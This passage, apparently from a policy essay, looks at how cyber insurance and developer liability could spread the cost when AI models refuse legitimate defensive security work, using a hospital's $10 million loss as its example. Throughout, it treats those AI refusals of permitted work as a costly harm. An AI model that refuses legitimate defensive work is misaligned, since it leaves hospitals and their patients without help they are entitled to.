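Insurance spreads a loss over many organizations without reducing the total. If a policy covered $9 million of the hospital's $10 million loss, the hospital's own expected cost from blocked work would fall from $36,000 to $3,600. The insurer would have to collect the other $32,400 through premiums. If it charged all hospitals the same, those with good alternatives to a model that refuses the work would subsidize those without. A small hospital might still be much better off with insurance, because it can budget for a premium but may not survive a $10 million loss.

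Many small organizations have no cyber insurance. *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover* (Hinton, 2026) cites an estimate from a consultant at the reinsurer Munich Re that fewer than 10% of small businesses in Britain and Europe buy it, compared with perhaps 20% to 30% in the United States. Uninsured businesses have to cover the cost some other way. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025) describes small businesses passing the cost of cybercrime to their customers. Hospitals are less able to do this because Medicare sets much of what they are paid.

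Cyber insurance premiums do not yet seem to reflect the risk from AI. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that prices were still falling in October despite warnings from the head of JPMorgan Chase. If insurers have not priced in AI-assisted attacks, they probably have not priced in AI refusals of legitimate defensive work either.

Developers would need their own insurance if the law made them liable, and experts disagree about whether they could get it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are acting as regulators by excluding AI risks. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, describes a RAND study that found most insurers have not stated whether their policies cover AI losses. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue more optimistically in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*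 that existing liability policies cover many AI claims without mentioning AI, and that specialized policies will grow as cyber insurance did.

Insurers could help small hospitals even without a change in the law. Many already choose the firms that respond to their customers' breaches, and they could require those firms to have an access tier or a tested open-weight model. That would raise w for every insured hospital. Insurers could also ask on each claim form whether an AI model had refused a request during the incident, and what the staff did next. A few years of answers would replace some of the guesses in the formula with data.
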